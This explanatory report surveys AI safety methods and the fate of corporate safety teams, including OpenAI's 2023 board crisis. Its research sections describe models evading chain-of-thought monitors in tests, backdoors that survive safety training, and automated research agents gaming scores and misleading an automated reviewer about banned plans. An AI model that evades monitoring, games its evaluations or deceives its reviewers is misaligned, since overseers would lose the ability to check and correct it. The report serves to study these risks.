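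The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single latent could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 latents fit them but did worse than the probe on new jailbreaks, where the team had predicted it would do better. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

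The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before making the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe as well.

Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders, though they kept them for tasks such as investigating puzzling behaviour in models. They did not think their own result was enough to justify the change, but other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match the autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the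 researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, repeatedly saw the advantage disappear once they found a strong method to compare them with.

The DeepMind team could not tell whether the autoencoders had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept. A later experiment makes the first explanation more plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, so this result does not settle the question.

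This episode is evidence against sparse autoencoders, but the team handled it well. They chose a test that their preferred method could fail, published the details when it did, and moved on to other work. Other researchers can dispute the team's conclusion by repeating the test, which they could not do with MIRI's private research.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Another safety method, reading a model's reasoning, worked well enough for companies to rely on it but then became less dependable. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can read these steps, or have another model read them, for signs that the model is about to cheat or exceed its instructions. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says that reading the chain of thought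 was one of the only ways investigators could piece together July's attack on Hugging Face.

In mid-2025 several OpenAI employees, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

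OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence when the model is also better at avoiding detection. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to check alignment that did not depend on the chain of thought.

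Part of Astra's design may make the problem worse. OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same part of its network several times without writing anything down in between. According to Kahn, studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied to critics that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. OpenAI's overview did not say what had caused the decline.

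Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that rivals might use the technique more heavily even if OpenAI did not. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. A company can preserve this safety check in its own models, but it may have higher costs than competitors that do not.

### Do several imperfect methods add up to safety?

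Since no method is fully reliable, companies increasingly plan to use several at once, an approach called defence in depth that is common in fields such as nuclear power. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far this would work for seven alignment techniques.

| Technique | Basic idea |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People judge a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer |
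| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI judges the outputs against written principles |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and, ideally, surpasses it |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one |
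| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the activations linked to concepts such as honesty |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world |

The benefit of combining techniques depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, and the developer would be safer with a single technique that failed 1% of the time. Even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats every technique keeps the risk at 1% or higher, however many techniques the developer adds.

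Dung and Mai checked the techniques against seven conditions that might make many of them fail. One is that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance involved in making a system safe. Keeping a model's reasoning readable could carry such a tax. Another is that AI capabilities may increase so much or so suddenly that techniques that worked on earlier models stop working.

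They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out evaluations and monitoring, which companies also use as layers of defence. But there is some experimental evidence of shared failure. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models a hidden fault that appeared only when a prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could not reliably remove it.

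Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to give extra weight to techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. This may be difficult in practice, because companies can easily add human feedback, AI feedback and representation engineering to their existing training methods, whereas Scientist AI would need a new kind of system.

### Progress that researchers can measure

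Alignment research can also appear to succeed when it has achieved little. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues ran dozens of language models on standard tests of ability and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then measured how strongly safety test scores correlated with it. Many safety tests, including popular ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, showed a strong correlation, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Other tests, such as those for social bias, showed much weaker correlations.

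If scores on a safety test correlate strongly with general ability, they are likely to improve without special safety research. The test may still be relevant to safety, because a more truthful model is arguably safer whatever made it more truthful. To show that a safety method works, researchers need to compare models that differ in the method but not much in general ability.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes a similar comparison and provides the best evidence here that alignment research can succeed quickly. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in 2023 partly to build an automated alignment researcher. Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built a narrow version of one. They chose ten faults that public tests already measured, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)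 and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each fault, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. The agents had about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt, and could see one another's results. A method's score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance it closed. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests, and a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

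For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and they produced 30 ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it.

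Another trial was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a banned plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision about whether an agent had cheated, so the researcher and its overseer may have shared blind spots. The monitoring also relied partly on reading the agents' chains of thought.

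Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research where success is hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing such research may make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if the AIs are not trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. This would be worse than what happened at MIRI, where the researchers knew that their project had failed.

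The study is good evidence against MIRI's claim that alignment research is too slow, but only for faults that researchers can already measure. MIRI is mainly worried about AI far smarter than people, which may have faults that nobody has yet seen in weaker models. Automated researchers have no score to improve for such a fault until someone devises a test for it.

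## What happened to the safety teams inside AI companies?

A safety team inside a company can have good ideas and still fail, because the company controls its staffing and computing power and decides whether anyone must listen to it. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI. In December 2023 the company divided its safety work among three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed new models for severe dangers, and Superalignment worked on controlling future AI more capable than people. By August 2026 OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and two smaller teams, and had moved its safety staff under a research executive. According to one disputed account, it had also disbanded Preparedness.

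### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

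OpenAI's compute promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the total. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that compute used outside the Superalignment team counted.

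For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team. All six said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. One person said nobody told the team how the 20% would be spread over four years, whether as 5% a year or perhaps as 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

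In April 2026, a *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That figure does not strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company could have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. The four years end in July 2027, so the company could still claim to have kept the promise through other teams. Nobody could check that claim unless OpenAI published how much compute it has used for alignment since 2023.

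Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached what he called a "breaking point" (quoted in BTW Media). Palazzolo writes in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also thought Superalignment had too little say over the company's work.

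Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about compute. The sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start.

The refusals may have been part of a wider pattern rather than a sign of particular hostility to safety. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* describes similar complaints from researchers who do not work on language models, including the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators. Those complaints came about two years later, but they suggest that OpenAI gives less compute to any work that does not serve its main product. Alignment differed in that OpenAI had publicly promised it compute.

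Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work should concentrate on rigorously testing models under development, with less emphasis on theories about how to control future ones. This was a real disagreement about method. Some prominent researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that fears about superintelligence were overblown, and on their view the change would have done little harm. But the change was a retreat from OpenAI's statement ten months earlier that existing techniques would not work on superintelligence and that new breakthroughs were necessary.

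### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company divided his team among other departments. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Brundage said he was helping transfer some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment, a team Altman had announced a month earlier.

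Mission Alignment then lasted about 16 months. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the team's members to other roles. The team had seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a broader description from OpenAI, which included keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

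The team's seven people could not have tested all of OpenAI's models, so when OpenAI closed it, the company probably lost an advocate for safety rather than a safeguard. But any project that had moved to the team from AGI Readiness now had to move again. Gizmodo noted that Achiam resigned in July 2026, a few days before the company's head of safety systems did.

### The 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

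Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, left as the company merged its safety and research organisations. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

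Preparedness had already changed leaders several times. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

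In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI reportedly called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

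OpenAI denies the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not dispute that different senior staff are responsible for different risks. These staff share a boss, but OpenAI's statement does not identify anyone below Jain whose main job is to combine their assessments. The Safety Advisory Group could do this, but OpenAI had not published its members' names when Obsolete reported on it in 2025, and Sandhini Agarwal, who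 chaired it then, left OpenAI in July 2026.

If several teams were already sharing the work in April 2025, the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than it appeared from the headlines. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many people worked full-time on preparedness before and after July, and who signs the overall assessment of each model.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (August 2026) reported that in early September Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to the company's global affairs organisation, which handles public policy and lobbying. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify dangers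 in new models.

Google said it was uniting its safety and responsibility teams to give them more influence, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI gave a similar reason for moving its safety staff closer to the people who build models. The stated reason is therefore little help in judging whether either change will work. Google is keeping its team together, so the main risk is that its members will hear about problems later, or that lobbyists will influence how they describe those problems.

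Older cases mostly involve teams that worked on harms such as bias, not catastrophic risk. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. The team continued under a new executive, but without the two leaders most willing to criticise the company.

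Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in the company and left about seven. An executive told the team that Microsoft wanted more of this work to happen inside product teams. Microsoft laid off the rest five months later, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products.

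The table includes only teams that companies closed, merged, moved or reorganised, so it cannot show how long a typical safety team lasts.

| Team | Founded | Ended or moved | Lifespan | Official reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | To integrate the work across research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear | None beyond its head's departure | Several teams, including Mission Alignment |
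| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |
| OpenAI Safety Systems | By December 2023 | Moved July 2026 | Continues | Closer coordination with model development | Under the vice president of research and safety |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Late 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Over 2½ years | "Streamlining", reportedly | Separate leaders for each risk, under the head of safety |
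| Google DeepMind responsibility team | Unclear | Move planned for September 2026 | Continues | To give safety work more influence | Google's global affairs organisation |
| Google Ethical AI | By 2018 | Reorganised February 2021 | Continued under new leaders | To bring responsible AI work together | A new responsible AI group |
| Microsoft ethics and society | By 2020 | March 2023 | At least 2 years | To put more of the work in product teams | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
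| Meta Responsible AI | 2019 | November 2023 | About 4 years | To help the work meet future needs | Generative AI and infrastructure teams |

### Do specialists have more influence in a central team or in product teams?

Critics of these changes think a company that dissolves a central safety team loses the only group that can see all of a model's risks together and object to its release. For example, one specialist might accept a model's hacking skills and another might accept its ability to work unsupervised, but the combination could be dangerous. Specialists may also hesitate to delay a launch if the manager who wants it decides their pay and promotion.

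Defenders reply that specialists have more influence when they work beside the developers. A separate team may see a model only shortly before release, when changes are hard to make, and managers can record its warnings without acting on them. Chen said the merger would give OpenAI's safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

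A company can embed safety specialists in other teams and still keep a central safety team. Banks, for instance, often put risk staff in trading units while keeping an independent risk department. The disagreement matters most when a company closes its central team and offers embedded specialists as a replacement.

Superalignment fits neither view well. It was a separate team with famous leaders and a public promise of resources, but it could not get the chips it asked for. Its influence seems to have depended on Sutskever. Similarly, a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". MIRI's dialogue about the trading-drone company predicted this problem for advisers who have to win every argument. A central team does not guarantee a full view of safety work either. Another former employee recalled that safety procedures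 at OpenAI were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

#### Staff numbers and resignations

If embedding works, most of the transferred specialists should still be doing safety work a year later, and their total number should hold steady or grow. The best public figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained that August. He did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described them as people "individually giving up". But he also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

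Kokotajlo's estimate is useful but limited, because he was a critic who had already left and he did not count people working on the safety of existing models. Executives have also left OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety. TNW cites a count of twelve executive departures in 2026. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), one source described the recent exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, though the source was not speaking specifically about safety staff.

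Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in 2024 that the resignations were a warning sign, because people who feared an AI catastrophe would give up perhaps the best position from which to prevent one only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. But they had other places to go. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on alignment. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish. Their departures show that they thought they could do more elsewhere, which is a serious criticism of OpenAI but a weaker one than saying it had clearly abandoned its support for safety work.

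Silence from other former staff is not good evidence that they were satisfied. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Some people who resigned have given clear public warnings. For example, Fortune (2025) reported in January that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had quit OpenAI and called the race to AGI a "risky gamble".

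#### Compute

Compute would be a fairer measure than headcount, because a company can keep safety researchers on its payroll without letting them run large experiments. If embedding these researchers in other teams gives them more influence, their share of the company's compute should rise, or at least not fall, after the teams merge. The only public figures for Superalignment are anonymous estimates from before it closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can make the comparison.

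Embedding also makes safety spending harder to measure. When one training run makes a model both more capable and better behaved, a company can count the run's entire cost as safety spending. A useful figure would separate experiments that safety staff chose from training the company would have done anyway.

#### Power to delay a release

The most informative evidence would be a record of each time safety staff asked for a delay or restriction, who opposed it and what happened. OpenAI has not published such a record, but two episodes give some idea of how its safety arrangements worked under pressure.

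In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. By then, several teams shared the preparedness work, according to an OpenAI spokesperson. If the report was right, embedded specialists had not prevented the cut. The spokesperson told *Obsolete* that the criticism was not "very fair" and that OpenAI's safety practices were still rigorous.

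In August 2026, after the merger, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, so someone at the company could still slow or stop a dangerous project. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and it is unclear whether the embedded specialists persuaded the company's leaders or the leaders acted on their own. The decision also came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when politicians were demanding answers and a careless release would have had unusually serious consequences. There would be much better evidence that embedding works if safety staff won a delay that product leaders opposed, with no recent incident to help them.

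## Did boards and ethics councils restrain the companies?

Safety staff who lose an argument with product leaders may still be able to appeal to a board or council. AI companies have set up several of these bodies, with formal powers that range from giving advice to dismissing the chief executive.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, believed DeepMind had turned down a better financial offer partly because Google promised a "neutral ethics and safety board" to oversee its work. He had not seen the details of the negotiations, according to press coverage republished by the Oxford Martin School.

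According to the same coverage, the board had made no public progress. DeepMind had meanwhile set up a separate panel for its health projects, whose members included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. That panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. DeepMind could evidently run an ethics panel in public, but it kept the main board private, so outsiders cannot tell what that board had the power to stop or whether it ever objected to anything.

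DeepMind's founders also wanted legal independence from Google. They thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build, so they considered a legal structure used by non-profit groups. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, told staff that the negotiations with Google were over, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Fudzilla (2021) named two people from DeepMind on that board: Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder who had moved to Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, who was about to join it.

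DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when it could still choose another buyer. Once Google owned the company, the founders could ask for independence but could not make Google grant it. A board of Google executives would know the business well and might still catch a harmful project. But its members would be poorly placed to resolve a conflict between safety and Google's profits, because they worked for Google.

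### Google's nine-day council

Google had also tried outside oversight. On 26 March 2019 its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to review the company's AI projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). The council would have had eight members and met four times that year, as Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Google wanted its advice on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, but gave it no power to stop a project.

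Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google staff had started a petition against another. The petition was against Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Staff objected to her views on transgender people and immigration. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that it was ending the council, which "can't function as we wanted".

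The council therefore never had a chance to disagree with Google about a product. The staff who signed the petition objected to a member of the council, not to outside advice, so Google could have chosen new members and carried on. Instead it dropped the council, and no outsider had the right to prevent that.

### What OpenAI's board could do on paper

OpenAI's board had much more power. OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit kept legal control of it. OpenAI also capped investors' returns and let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake. Those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission.

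Altman presented the board as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

But the directors depended on Altman for information about the company. Several former directors described this problem in 2026, when they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said the structure could resist investor pressure only if executives kept the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Helen Toner, another director, said she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Sutskever, then also a director, said he had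 spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to RTÉ.

Altman disputed this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he blamed some of the conflict on "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Musk owns a competing AI company and had an interest in making Altman look bad. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had acted on their complaints in 2023, before Musk brought the case.

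### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman would leave. OpenAI (2023) said he was "not consistently candid" with the board, and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The four directors behind the decision were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman was meant to stay at the company but quit that day. Three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

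By Saturday 18 November investors and senior staff were pressing the board to bring Altman back. McCauley testified that, after the dismissal, directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

On Sunday 19 November Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters for talks, but the board refused to reinstate him. That night it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest up to $13 billion in OpenAI, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

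On Monday 20 November staff circulated a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed and apologised for his role. Investors were considering legal action, and some customers were talking to rivals, including Anthropic.

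On Tuesday 21 November OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. When Altman formally returned on 29 November, he announced that Sutskever would no longer be a director, according to Fortune (2023).

### Why did the board lose?

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that they had acted within their "broad discretion". But that right gave them no way to keep the staff, investors and customers that OpenAI needed to survive.

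Many employees had money at stake. When the board acted, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The company's collapse would probably have ended the sale. Investors could have lost their whole investment, and one venture capital firm helped draft the staff letter, according to Fortune (2023). This doesn't prove that employees signed for the money. Some admired Altman or distrusted the board, and others may have signed because almost everyone around them had.

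Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave more credible. An employee who resigns alone takes a large risk, but Microsoft offered everyone a job alongside their colleagues and their old boss. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

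The offer also weakened the board's last option, which was to let OpenAI collapse. The staff letter alleged that the directors had said this could be consistent with the company's mission, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, those of a charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would carry on with much the same work and the non-profit would have no authority over them, so even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to give in.

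Nobody knows how many employees would have left. The Irish Times reported on the Monday that the board was willing to test this, but it gave way the next day. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the 97% figure probably overstates how many people OpenAI would have lost.

The rival explanation is that the board lost because it handled the dismissal badly. According to the summary of WilmerHale's findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors rushed the decision without warning important stakeholders, fully investigating their own concerns, or giving Altman a chance to respond.

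Murati's testimony supports this explanation because she shared some of the board's concerns. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she wanted him back because she thought that the company might fall apart and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". If the directors had prepared a detailed case and won her support first, they might have kept enough staff to survive.

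Toner has since said that the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have worked to stop them. That may justify giving him no warning, but it does not explain why they gave staff so little detail after the announcement, when Altman already knew and they badly needed allies.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, but the directors would still have faced investors who wanted Altman back and a partner willing to hire the whole company. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." A safeguard is weak if it depends on a few part-time directors outmanoeuvring a popular chief executive.

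WilmerHale also found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the crisis showed how hard it was for the board to remove a chief executive it distrusted, but not whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. A board might find it easier to delay one release, because staff have less reason to threaten to leave over a delay. But it would first have to know about the danger, and McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

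WilmerHale's findings are open to question. According to OpenAI (2023), Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. The firm had access to more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the firm separated a loss of trust from a concern about safety.

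### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI later considered a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. In May 2025 it said the non-profit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025), and in October it completed a restructuring. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company that must consider a stated mission and other people's interests as well as its shareholders' profits.

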